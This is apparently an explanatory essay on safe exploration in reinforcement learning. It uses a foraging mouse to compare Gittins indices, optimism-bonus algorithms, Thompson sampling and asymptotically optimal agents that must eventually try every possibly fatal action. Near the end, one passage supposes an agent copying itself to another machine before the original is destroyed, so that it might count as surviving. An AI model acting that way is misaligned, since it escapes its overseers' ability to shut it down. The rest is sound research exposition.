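Suppose a mouse can make each of two raids once, in either order. Raid A brings 10 meals and has a 50% chance of killing the mouse after it has eaten them. Raid B brings 3 meals and has a 10% chance of killing the mouse after it has eaten them. There is no discounting. If the mouse starts with A, it expects 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5 meals. If it starts with B, it expects 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 meals. The mouse should therefore start with B, although B brings less than a third as much food.

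The indices give the same order, with 10/0.5 = 20 for A and 3/0.1 = 30 for B. This works for any two raids. If r is the reward and q the chance of death, starting with A is better when r_A + (1 − q_A)r_B > r_B + (1 − q_B)r_A, which simplifies to r_A/q_A > r_B/q_B. An agent that divided reward by time would wrongly start with A, because both raids take one step and A has the larger reward.

The mouse also delays A only because of the danger. If neither raid could kill it and it discounted the future even slightly, it would start with A. Its behavior therefore meets the definition of caution without an added penalty for risk.

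In this version the mouse still makes both raids, because it has nothing else to lose by dying. If it has a home worth 25 meals to return to afterwards, raid B is still worthwhile, because 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.5 is more than 25, but raid A isn't, because 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 22.5 is less. An option's index is therefore the highest future value that an agent should be willing to risk on it. A mouse whose future is worth 15 meals should make both raids, and one whose future is worth 40 should make neither.

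The result extends beyond single raids. Cowan, Katehakis and Ross (2023), in *Optimal activation of halting multi-armed bandit models*, studied arms that an agent can try repeatedly, where the first arm to halt ends the whole game. They mention a catastrophic breakdown as one way an arm might halt. They divided each arm's future into blocks of consecutive tries and valued each block by its reward divided by its chance of halting. When the agent chooses each block to maximize this ratio, an arm's later blocks are never worth more than its earlier ones. A better block is therefore never hidden behind a worse one, and always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal. *Multiarmed bandits under general depreciation and commitment* proves a similar result when each arm has its own discount factors, which may be random.

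*Index Policies for Shooting Problems* applies these indices to air defence, where a shooter engages targets one at a time and tries to maximise its return before it is destroyed. It should fire next at the target with the highest index.

### The burrow's index as the danger rises

For the burrow at γ = 0.9, the mouse stays if it finds the store and leaves if it finds nothing. If it dies on entry with probability p, its expected reward is R = 6(1 − p), and the chance that everything ends before it leaves is Q = p + 0.28(1 − p). The 0.28 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, because a mouse that survives the entrance has a 20% chance of finding the store, where it stays until it dies, and an 80% chance of finding nothing, in which case it faces the usual 10% background risk for one step.

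| Risk of death on entry | Index of the burrow | Index if the fatal outcome were only an empty burrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| 24% | 10.1 | 19.3 |
| 40% | 6.3 | 17.3 |
| 76% | 1.7 | 10.1 |

The mouse's home is worth 10 meals, so the mouse stops entering when the risk reaches just over 24%. The Bellman equation gave the same threshold for γ = 0.9. The two results must match because the retirement payment and the home patch have the same role in the calculation.

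The last column separates the effect of caution from the effect of a lower chance of finding food. At a 10% risk of death, the index falls by 6.1 meals. Only 0.8 of that is due to the lower chance of finding a store, and the other 5.3 is due to the mouse being unable to leave if things go badly. The total drop is still little more than a quarter of the burrow's index, and the mouse still goes in.

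The optimal agent is much more cautious when it faces the danger again on every visit. Suppose an open seed patch provides 3 meals per visit, but each visit ends with some chance that an owl kills the mouse. The mouse can instead stay at home for 1 meal per step. It should use the patch if the risk per visit is below 22% at γ = 0.9, 2% at γ = 0.99 or 0.2% at γ = 0.999. The burrow's limit was between 24% and 29% for all three values. The limits differ because one safe visit to the burrow can secure a better food supply for life, whereas each visit to the patch adds only 2 meals and risks all future ones.

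The patch also shows that the bonus can become negative. With a 25% risk of death and γ = 0.9, the patch's index is 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 9.2 meals, which is the value of a safe income of 0.92 meals per step, even though a visit brings 3. The old lower bound no longer holds, because the agent can't be sure of surviving one try and then stopping. A weaker bound still holds. The index is at least the reward of one try divided by 1 − γs, where s is the chance of surviving the try.

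Not knowing the exact danger makes the mouse bolder, as it does with repeated entries into burrows of unknown hazard. The 25% risk at the patch was known. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of no owl or of an owl that kills on half the visits. The risk on the first visit is still 25%, but the index is 17.7 instead of 9.2, so the mouse should now leave home for the patch.

### Where the index stops working

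Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", and several of its conditions fail for a real mouse. The most important of these is that the options must be independent, so that the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one. Presman and Sonin note that the index rule is not optimal in general when the options are dependent. In the endless row of burrows that are either all lethal or all safe, the index rule keeps the mouse at home at a 40% risk, because the index of a single burrow is below the value of home. With full planning, as before, the mouse accepts risks of up to 65%.

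The index rule can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the mouse could walk along the hedge to see whether there are snakes in the field. The walk would bring no food, so its index would be zero and the rule would never choose it, even when the walk would be well worth taking before entering a burrow. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* weakens the requirement of full independence to a form of conditional independence. An unknown hazard common to every burrow still violates this weaker condition, because a safe visit to one burrow changes the odds at the rest.

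The Gittins index theorem doesn't cover looking before entering, even when the burrows are unrelated, because it allows the agent to choose between options but not between different ways of pursuing the same option. Scully and Terenin list optional inspection among the extensions for which the index is generally only an approximation. For example, at γ = 0.99 and a 5% risk, a mouse with a home worth 100 meals should spend a step looking into the burrow first, while a mouse with a home worth only 10 should go straight in, since it has less to protect. The best way to approach the burrow depends on what else the mouse has, so an index computed from the burrow alone can't determine it. This gap is serious because looking first was the form of caution that helped over the widest range of risks.

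The theorem also requires untried options to remain available and unchanged. New options can still appear. In Presman and Sonin's model, testing one option can reveal others, but the agent can turn to any available option at the next step. A mouse deep in one burrow can't do that, since it has to walk to the next one. *Index policies for discounted bandit problems with availability constraints* proves that when arms are only sometimes available, no index rule is best in every case. If a snake can move in while the mouse is elsewhere, the problem becomes a "restless" bandit. *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems* describes this class as intractable, though index rules often do well as approximations, including in some problems where switching between options carries a penalty.

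Sonin points out that the theorem allows the danger to vary from place to place but not over time. It therefore doesn't cover fixed deadlines, or a mouse that is unsure of its background hazard and so discounts by 1/(1 + kt). In a two-armed example in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), the index rule switches to the second arm once that arm's expected reward passes about 0.08, while exact Bayesian planning switches only at about 0.12. In the paper's simulations with two arms and short deadlines, however, the two methods behaved almost identically.

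A limit on the number of tries can reverse the ranking. A problem solution on MIT OpenCourseWare ranks quiz questions by the same kind of index as Mitten's trials, but uses expected reward alone when the player can answer only one of two questions. Similarly, a mouse with time for one raid and no later rewards to lose should choose A for its 10 meals and ignore the 50% chance of death.

The analysis so far also assumes a prior. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou and Honda (2022) studied agents without a prior in bandits where ruin ends the process. They proved that no policy can keep its losses relative to the best policy growing more slowly than time. They offered a policy with a weaker guarantee, that it cannot be improved in one world without becoming worse in another.

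The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* described the Gittins index as combining an action's expected payoff with the value of the information it would bring. It reported that nobody had found an equivalent for problems with delayed rewards, where an agent's action today determines which choices it has tomorrow.

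## What optimism bonuses leave out

The Bellman equation over beliefs is too large to solve for most worlds, and the Gittins index covers only a narrow family of problems, so many learning programs use a simpler rule called optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the agent doesn't know where an action leads, it plans as though the result will be good. If the result is good, the agent collects the reward. If it is bad, the agent learns to avoid that action, but it can't do so if the bad result is death.

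Optimism bonuses can leave out Bayesian caution only in methods meant to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. Other optimistic methods have a different goal and use no prior.

### Treating the unknown as the best

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave the rule a very simple form. Its agent keeps a complete model of its world and always follows the best plan for that model. At the start, every action in the model gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. Once the agent has tried an action a set number of times, it replaces the imaginary destination with what it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such a plan either gets close to the best possible reward or soon takes the agent somewhere it still has to learn about.

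To apply this to the mouse, we divide all its meals by three so that the highest reward is 1. A stocked burrow then gives a reward of 1 per step, and home gives 1/3. Over ten steps home is worth 3.3, but R-max values the untried burrow at 10, so the mouse goes in. The chance of death doesn't affect the choice, because R-max has no prior. A mouse can enter a lethal burrow only once, but with four states, a planning length of ten steps and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires more than 4 billion entries before the entrance counts as known.

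Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied a more gradual version called MBIE-EB. The agent plans with the averages it has observed and adds a bonus of β/√n to each action, where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that state and β is a constant. The error in an average of n observations typically shrinks as 1/√n, so a large enough β keeps the estimate above the true value with high probability. The bonus is undefined when n is zero, so they set the value of an untried action to 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn. At γ = 0.9 this is again 10, compared with 3.3 for home, so the mouse goes in.

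### A bonus aimed at the Bayesian policy

The algorithm that Kolter and Ng proposed in 2009, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), does start from a prior. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

Ṽ_H(b, s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + β/(1 + α₀(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) Ṽ_(H−1)(b, s′) ]

H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and P averages over the agent's current belief b. The count α₀ includes both the agent's real tries of action a in state s and the imaginary tries in its prior (pseudo-counts). The earlier Beta(1, 9) prior has ten pseudo-counts.

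Unlike the exact Bayesian equation, this one includes a bonus and keeps the belief on the right-hand side at b instead of updating it to b′. The agent learns between decisions, but it plans as if its belief will stay fixed. It can't plan to listen at the entrance and go home if it hears a noise, because within the plan the noise wouldn't change its belief. The bonus therefore has to make up for all the value that learning might have.

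Kolter and Ng chose β = 2H². They showed that one new observation can change the predicted probabilities of an action's outcomes by at most 2/(1 + α₀) in total. Roughly, the agent can make at most H observations within its plan, and each change in probability can affect at most H units of reward, which gives a bonus of 2H²/(1 + α₀). They proved that with this bonus, BEB's estimate is never below the Bayes-optimal value. The bonus is large because it has to cover the most that learning could be worth in any world.

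The main theorem about BEB guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The theorem requires the agent to stop updating its belief about an action once α₀ passes 4H³/ε. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the agent stops updating after 40,000 tries, and the bound allows about 100 million steps that miss the ε target for each pair of state and action.

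Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, reported fixable errors in this proof and gave their own analysis of BEB for discounted rewards. They also proposed BOLT, an alternative without a bonus. For each action, BOLT picks the most favorable outcome and plans as if that outcome had already been observed η extra times. They proved that BOLT's value estimate is also never below the Bayes-optimal value when η = H.

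### The burrow with a bonus

Suppose the mouse has ten steps ahead of it and can enter the burrow only on the first. Home is worth 3.3, and entering is worth 4.4(1 − p), where p is the risk of death. These are the values we had at γ = 0.9, divided by three, so the Bayes-optimal mouse again enters when p is below 24%. (If the mouse could wait, a planner that looks exactly ten steps ahead might put off a risky entry until the last step, when it has little left to lose. Giving the mouse a single chance avoids this.)

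With H = 10, β is 200. If the prior for entering is worth one pseudo-count, the bonus is 200/2 = 100, although no mouse can earn more than 10 in ten steps. A mouse following BEB therefore enters whatever p is, even if it is sure that the burrow is lethal. Kolter and Ng's proof also works if the bonus is capped at H, but a bonus of 10 is still three times the value of staying at home.

The correct bonus in this example would be zero. Planning with the average model already gives the right answer, because it includes the mouse's return home from an empty burrow.

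If the prior has 999 pseudo-counts, the bonus falls to 0.2 and most of the caution returns. The table shows the highest risk of death at which the mouse enters, which is 24% in every row for the Bayes-optimal mouse.

| Pseudo-counts in the prior | BEB with β = 200 | BEB with β = 2.5 | BOLT with η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any risk | 53% | any risk |
| 9 | any risk | 30% | any risk |
| 99 | 70% | 25% | 40% |
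| 999 | 29% | 24% | 26% |

The number of pseudo-counts measures how much evidence the mouse has about the danger, not how great the danger is. Unlike the Bayes-optimal mouse, a mouse following BEB prefers a poorly known risk to a well-known one of the same size, even for a single visit. At a 40% risk, it stays out only if the prior is worth at least 288 observations. It therefore accepts unfamiliar dangers that it would avoid if they were familiar, which is the reverse of neophobia.

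A designer could restore the caution by giving the agent a very strong prior, but the prior would have to be right. Kolter and Ng found that small priors made little difference to BEB, but a strong and mistaken prior reduced its reward. Such a prior shrinks the bonus and gives the agent a poor model.

The table has a column for β = 2.5 because Kolter and Ng used that value in their simulations. Their test world was a chain of five states in which the agent can move forward or return to the start, and its actions have the opposite effect one time in five. With H = 6, the theorem requires β = 72. Kolter and Ng tried a wide range of values, chose 2.5 as the best, and noted that the theorem's value is usually much too large in practice. Araya-López and colleagues found the same in a similar chain. With a prior that treats every action separately, BEB earned 343 at β = 1 and 165 at β = 150, while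 an agent with no bonus earned 230. BOLT was less sensitive, earning 290 at η = 7 and 279 at η = 150.

With the smaller bonus, nine pseudo-counts are enough to bring the mouse's threshold down to 30%. Much of the recklessness therefore comes from the large β that the proof requires. A designer who ignores the proof can avoid that part, but then has to find a good β. Araya-López and colleagues point out that one usually can't tune an algorithm for each new problem, because the problem's model is unknown. Tuning by trial and error is even harder if a bad setting kills the agent.

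### Why the guarantee permits death

BEB's theorem doesn't rule out this behaviour, because it allows hundreds of millions of errors and entering counts as only one. A step is an error if the policy's expected reward is more than ε below the best possible from the same state and belief. At a 40% risk, entering is worth 2.64 and staying is worth 3.33, so entering is an error for any ε below 0.69. If the mouse dies, the best possible value is 0 and the mouse earns 0, so every later step counts as optimal.

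This measure, used for BEB, comes from earlier work on PAC-MDP algorithms. The definition in Strehl, Li and Littman's *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009) limits how many steps an agent may act badly on, but not when those steps occur or "how poorly" the agent acts on them. Strehl and Littman also proposed measuring average loss, the average difference between the best possible reward from each state the agent visits and what it then earns. A mouse that dies on its first step loses 3.3 on that step and nothing afterwards, so its average loss over 1,000 steps looks excellent, at about 0.003.

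R-max has a similar loophole. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its average reward from the worst possible starting state. If one state is lethal, that value is 0 for every policy, so by this measure a policy that leads straight into a lethal burrow is as good as any other. They were aware that the definition might seem too easy to satisfy, but reply that a learner with no prior knowledge can't be expected to guess which action avoids a bad state. They also say that their results are mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other.

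Strehl and Littman similarly reason, using an example like the "Heaven or Hell" world, that it seems unfair to penalize an agent that knows nothing for a wrong first guess. One earlier solution was to return the agent to a fixed starting state after each trial. Another is to judge the agent only on how it acts from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent that has entered "Hell" counts as successful by the second standard, since all its actions are equally good from then on.

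The excuse is reasonable for an agent without a prior, but it doesn't apply to BEB. A prior gives the mouse a definite best policy from the first step, even if some burrows are lethal, and entering at a 40% risk lowers its expected future reward by 21%. Lidayan and colleagues include this loss in their Bayesian regret, which adds up, over all steps, the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the one the agent took, both calculated under the agent's beliefs. A fatal gamble therefore adds its expected loss to the total. Kolter and Ng could have counted this loss too, but they used a standard designed for agents without a prior.

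### Bonuses that depend on the spread

A bonus based only on counts is the same for a burrow that is probably safe and one that is probably lethal. Other methods make more use of the agent's beliefs.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced BOKLE in *Bayesian optimistic Kullback–Leibler exploration*. BOKLE considers every model within a certain distance of the average one and plans with the most favourable. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The permitted distance shrinks roughly as 1/n² as evidence builds up. They proved that BOKLE, like BEB and BOLT, is close to Bayes-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. BOKLE is slightly less optimistic than the other two because its estimate may fall slightly below the Bayesian value.

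Lee and colleagues also showed that, once the agent has plenty of evidence, BOKLE behaves as though it received a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the value of the next state. This is awkward when one of the next states is death, because the risk of dying can increase the bonus. For a burrow that can't be lethal, the possible values are 10 for a store and 3 for an empty burrow, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Adding a 40% risk of death, which has a value of 0, raises the standard deviation to 3.1, so the bonus is slightly larger. The burrow is still less attractive overall because its average value falls much more, from 4.4 to 2.64.

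BOKLE earned more reward than BEB and BOLT in three test worlds: the chain, a pair of loops and a river that the agent has to swim up. The agent can get back to where it started in all three, so these worlds don't test caution.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* tests its method in a world where the agent can die. The method's bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is about the probabilities in its model. An agent that knows a roof falls in on exactly half of all visits gets no bonus for visiting, because it is certain of the probability even though it can't predict the outcome of each visit. The method also works with structured priors, in which evidence from one place changes beliefs about another.

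The test was the game Hunt the Wumpus, in which an agent explores a cave of 16 squares. One square hides a monster that eats anyone who enters. Each of the others has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent notices a stench next to the monster and a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow, earns 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 on every other step. It starts with the true prior, and it has only one life, so it can't learn from dying.

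| Method | Average reward per life |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| Bonus shrinking as 1/n | 0.293 |
| Bonus shrinking as 1/√n | 0.291 |
| Average model with no bonus | 0.266 |
| BOSS, which combines several sampled worlds | 0.183 |

The agent with the variance bonus earned almost twice the reward of the agent with no bonus, so a bonus can help even in a deadly world. The agent with no bonus walked in a straight line until it felt a breeze and then usually fired its arrow towards the largest unexplored area. It avoided the pits but did too little to find the monster. The agent with the variance bonus looked for clues and took some calculated risks.

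This method keeps more of the Bayesian policy's caution for two reasons. The average model includes the chance of a pit on each square, so the agent takes into account what it would lose by dying. The bonus also disappears once the clues show whether a square contains a pit, because the variance there is then zero. A count-based bonus would still be at its largest on a square the agent knows contains a pit, because the agent has never entered it.

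The variance bonus doesn't distinguish between learning about a pit from a breeze and learning about it by falling in. The bonus is largest when a square has a 50% chance of containing a pit, because uncertainty is greatest there. Sorg and colleagues also saw the agent spend time locating more pits after it had found the monster, when the information was no longer useful.

The size of the bonus also matters. Sorg and colleagues got their best result by multiplying the uncertainty by 0.24. At a 40% risk, that would give the mouse's burrow a bonus of about 0.19, and the mouse would stay out. It would enter only if the risk were below about 28%, close to the Bayes-optimal threshold of 24%. But their proof uses a much larger multiplier. With four states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bonus for the same burrow would be about 1,400, and the mouse would stay out only if it were almost certain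 to die. The guarantee they prove again measures performance from the current state.

Sorg and colleagues also found that a bonus can make an agent too timid. When they made the 1/√n bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions from which it learned nothing, such as turning in circles. This is probably because those actions carried bonuses too, and an agent that dies can't collect any more of them, so the bonus works like extra reward for staying alive. The mouse in the earlier table had no safe bonus to collect, since the only one was inside the burrow. Whether a large bonus makes an agent reckless therefore depends partly on where else it can collect one.

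### Drawing a world at random

Thompson sampling, another common way to explore, uses no bonus. Before each decision, the agent draws one possible world at random, with probabilities given by its current belief, and acts as though that world were the real one. An uncertain agent therefore tries different actions at different times, and its choices become more consistent as its belief becomes more definite.

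Suppose the entrance stays open and the mouse uses this method with p at 40%. It draws a lethal burrow 40% of the time, an empty one 48% of the time and a stocked one 12% of the time. It enters only when it draws a stocked burrow. Otherwise it stays at home and learns nothing, so its belief doesn't change and it has the same 12% chance of entering on the next step. After 36 steps, there is only a 1% chance that it has never entered. Unless something else kills it first, the mouse is certain to enter eventually.

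The mouse's draw is independent of what is actually in the burrow. When it enters, it has a 40% chance of dying. If p were 99%, it would draw a stocked burrow only once in 500 steps on average, but it would still enter eventually and would then almost certainly die.

The long wait isn't caution, because the possibility of death has no effect on it. If we move the 40% from a lethal burrow to an empty one, the mouse still draws a stocked burrow 12% of the time and waits exactly as long. The Bayes-optimal mouse stays out forever when the 40% is on a lethal burrow and enters at once when it is on an empty one.

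BOSS, which had the lowest score in the cave, draws several worlds and plans as though it could choose between them in every state. With 20 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one world has a stocked burrow, so the mouse would probably go in on its first step. In the cave, BOSS turned and fired its arrow immediately, because the monster was in the line of fire in one of its sampled worlds.

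### Which methods had caution to lose

BEB, BOLT and BOKLE approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, and their guarantees compare them with that policy. The exact policy is cautious about the burrow, while BEB and BOLT with a weak prior enter it however high the risk. The claim that optimism bonuses lose Bayesian caution is right about these methods, although BOLT loses it through imagined evidence instead of an actual bonus. The loss also depends on the size of the optimism, so a strong prior or a smaller bonus than the proofs require can restore most of the caution.

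The claim doesn't apply to R-max or MBIE-EB, which aim for the best policy in the real environment and have no prior from which caution could come. Lee and colleagues point out that the Bayes-optimal policy is known in principle but hard to compute, while the best policy for the real environment is unknown. An agent has to explore more to find that unknown policy, which is why MBIE-EB's bonus shrinks as 1/√n and BEB's as 1/n. After 100 tries, MBIE-EB's bonus has fallen to a tenth of β and BEB's to about a hundredth.

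Methods that minimise regret in the real world also have a different goal. They usually assume regular resets or a communicating MDP, a world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues) uses a slightly weaker condition, a weakly communicating MDP, which also allows some states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. A world with both a lethal burrow and a safe home doesn't meet even this condition, because the mouse can stay at home forever but can't return there once it has died.

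Optimism is sensible if every error is recoverable, since a mistake then wastes only a little time. It becomes a problem in a world with traps. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note that assuming recoverability lets an algorithm explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited, but that most physical systems would break before they had explored much this way. They kept the exploration bonus but restricted the agent to policies they could guarantee were safe. In simulations of Martian terrain, their agent explored better than the classical methods. The safety in this approach comes from the restriction, which is effectively a danger term.

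Lidayan and colleagues analyze these additions by dividing the value of a situation into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value its physical state would have if it had learned nothing. Count-based bonuses correct agents that undervalue information, while other terms, such as penalties for bending a robot's joints too far, correct agents that overvalue risky states. On this view, an optimism bonus can make up for a planner's failure to value learning, but it doesn't indicate which states are dangerous. The rest of the value estimate has to account for danger, and the bonus must be small enough not to outweigh it.

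### Giving up on the better option

Kolter and Ng proved that if a bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, then in some world the agent has more than a 15% chance of forever acting worse than the best policy. BEB's bonus shrinks this fast, and they conclude that exact Bayesian exploration may also never find the best policy.

Their example has two options. One pays 1 on three-quarters of tries, but the agent doesn't know this. It does know that the other pays slightly less than 0.75 every time. If the agent has a run of bad luck with the first option, its estimate can fall so low that it prefers the second even with the bonus. It learns nothing new from the second option, so it never goes back to the first. The loss is small, since with β = 2.5 the proof requires the options' average payoffs to differ by less than 0.02 per try. Kolter and Ng saw little sign of the problem in their simulations.

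The loss can be much larger when the agent is avoiding death. The Bayes-optimal mouse refuses the burrow at a 40% risk, and if the burrow is in fact safe and stocked, the mouse misses two-thirds of the food it could have had.

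## Why a guarantee of learning the best policy rules out lasting caution

A mouse that forever refuses a safe, stocked burrow is choosing poorly, even if its prior makes the choice reasonable. Some theorists have therefore looked for agents that rely less on a good prior and eventually act as well as they can in whatever world they are in. This guarantee is called asymptotic optimality. Although it sets no deadline, an agent that meets it must keep trying possibly fatal actions for as long as they are available.

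### What the guarantee asks for

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of this guarantee. Both compare two values at each step t, given the history h_t so far. V*(h_t) is the most the agent could expect to earn from that point in the real world, and V^π(h_t) is what it will earn with its own policy π. Values lie between 0 and 1, scaled so that a steady reward of 0.25 per step has a value of 0.25.

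An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0. The weak version allows serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Mistakes on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would be acceptable.

The agent must achieve this with probability 1 in every world of some class. The class is usually all computable worlds, which are those a computer program could simulate, using random numbers if necessary. Such worlds can contain traps, change their rules halfway through, or never return to an earlier state.

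Both versions of the guarantee compare the agent's future reward only with the best it could earn from its current situation, so a mouse that has died in a burrow still satisfies them, as it did BEB's guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps. A guarantee of low regret is much harder to meet, because it compares the agent's reward with what it could have earned from the beginning.

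### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this weak demand dooms an agent in a dangerous world. To follow their proof, we can assume the highest possible reward is four meals per step and call it 1. The mouse's home then gives a reward of 0.25 per step, and a stocked burrow gives 0.75.

Suppose the mouse has entered a burrow n times, found nothing, and will never go in again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the mouse makes visit n + 1, after which every step gives a reward of 1. The mouse never makes that visit, so it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both worlds. In the second world it gets a reward of 0.25 per step forever, when one more visit would have raised that to 1.

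The second world is computable if the real one is, so the mouse isn't asymptotically optimal. To keep the guarantee, it must make visit n + 1. The same argument applies to visit n + 2 and every visit after that.

The mouse can't avoid this by staying away from the entrance, because the argument also applies to plans with several steps, such as walking across the field and going in. If the mouse kept setting out and turning back at the last moment, it would repeatedly be one step away from the imagined reward, and the gap would be large each time. Cohen and colleagues call the general result the "Try Everything" lemma. It says that if a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, respond to it infinitely often with each plan of fixed length that a program could carry out.

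The lemma needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that nothing in the real world lets the agent approach the maximum reward forever. A mouse that already received the maximum reward of 1 per step would lose nothing by ignoring an imaginary world that offered the same. The assumption holds in the mouse's field because even a stocked burrow gives only 0.75.

Suppose each visit has at least a 5% chance of killing the mouse, whatever happened on earlier visits. Its chance of surviving 100 visits is then at most 0.6%. The lemma requires infinitely many visits, so the mouse is certain to die eventually. The same is true for any fixed risk above zero.

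The theorem covers every kind of event, including death. In a world without a heaven, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that keep arising in a fixed share of all steps. A mouse could ignore a burrow that opened only on nights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and still be weakly optimal, but it could not ignore one that opened every tenth night.

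Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0. But an agent might copy itself to another machine before the original stopped receiving rewards, and then some people would say it had survived.

The theorem rules out only lasting caution. An asymptotically optimal mouse could stay at home for its first million steps, because the definition concerns only the limit. If γ is the chance of surviving each step, a mouse with γ = 0.99 will almost certainly die long before the millionth step, so the guarantee doesn't constrain what it does while alive. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, also see a tension between a guarantee about the distant future and an agent that discounts the future in favor of the present.

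### How the known agents explore

An agent cannot stay safe and keep the guarantee by exploring less and less often. Suppose the mouse enters the burrow with probability 1/t on step t, starting from step 2. If the burrow is harmless, the mouse will make about 13 visits on average in its first million steps. If the burrow is lethal, the mouse's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 1 in 1,000, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the probability of entering were 1/t² instead, half of the mice would never enter. Those mice would be safe, but they would miss any treasure inside, so the guarantee would fail.

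The strong version requires this kind of randomness. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can satisfy it in all computable worlds under any computable discount function. Such a policy would have to stop exploring at some point, and the world could then change without the agent noticing. A random policy can let its chance of exploring fall toward zero and still explore infinitely often.

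Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents designed for such general worlds. The first uses Thompson sampling. In the version by Leike and colleagues, the agent acts as if each world it draws were the real one until nearly all of the agent's discounted future has passed, instead of drawing a new world before every decision. The mouse still goes in eventually, because nothing it observes from outside can rule out a world where the next visit leads to treasure.

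Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the two values goes to zero for this agent. They also showed that the agent isn't strongly optimal, but left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal, but their conclusion doesn't depend on this because, they say, all three agents try everything, even in worlds with a heaven. Leike and colleagues had already warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it holds "hidden treasure".

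The second is BayesExp, which normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy but also calculates how much it could expect to learn from a period of pure exploration. If that amount is above a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it spends the whole period doing whatever it expects to be most informative. BayesExp is weakly optimal provided that its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast.

The third, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is strongly optimal under ordinary discounting. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to consider "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to be as informative as possible. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

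min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq makes a new random choice at every step, so it finishes a ten-step expedition only if it chooses to continue ten times in a row. It starts with a limited amount to learn, so its chance of exploring goes to zero.

BayesExp and Inq both measure information gain by how much the agent's beliefs are likely to change, and death can be very informative. Suppose a mouse gives a burrow a 40% chance of being lethal, 48% of being empty and 12% of being stocked. It can expect to gain 1.40 bits by going in. If we move the 40% from lethal to empty, the expected gain is only 0.53 bits. The possibility of death makes the burrow more attractive to an agent that seeks information, much as it increased the variance-based bonuses.

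Cohen and colleagues also ran the three agents in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave out rewards, and each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. Another agent, which left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, did better. So the danger can appear within a short test, at least where traps are this common. The comparison didn't include an agent that followed the Bayes-optimal policy, though that agent would have been the most useful one for judging Bayesian caution.

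### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop

The proof requires the hypothetical world with treasure to affect what the agent does, however unlikely that world is. A Bayes-optimal agent multiplies the treasure's value by its probability, and if the result is too small to justify the risk, it doesn't look for the treasure. It can do this because it isn't required to be asymptotically optimal.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. In his example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other leads through a series of steps with no reward, long enough to use up nearly all of the agent's discounted future. If the agent kept exploring, it would come to expect almost no reward from each attempt, and less than from the first action, so it eventually stops. If the world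 later changes so that exploring would give a reward of 1, the agent never finds out and gets 0.5 less reward per step than it could. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

This loss is avoidable in some classes of worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a result by Hutter for finite MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In these MDPs, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes.

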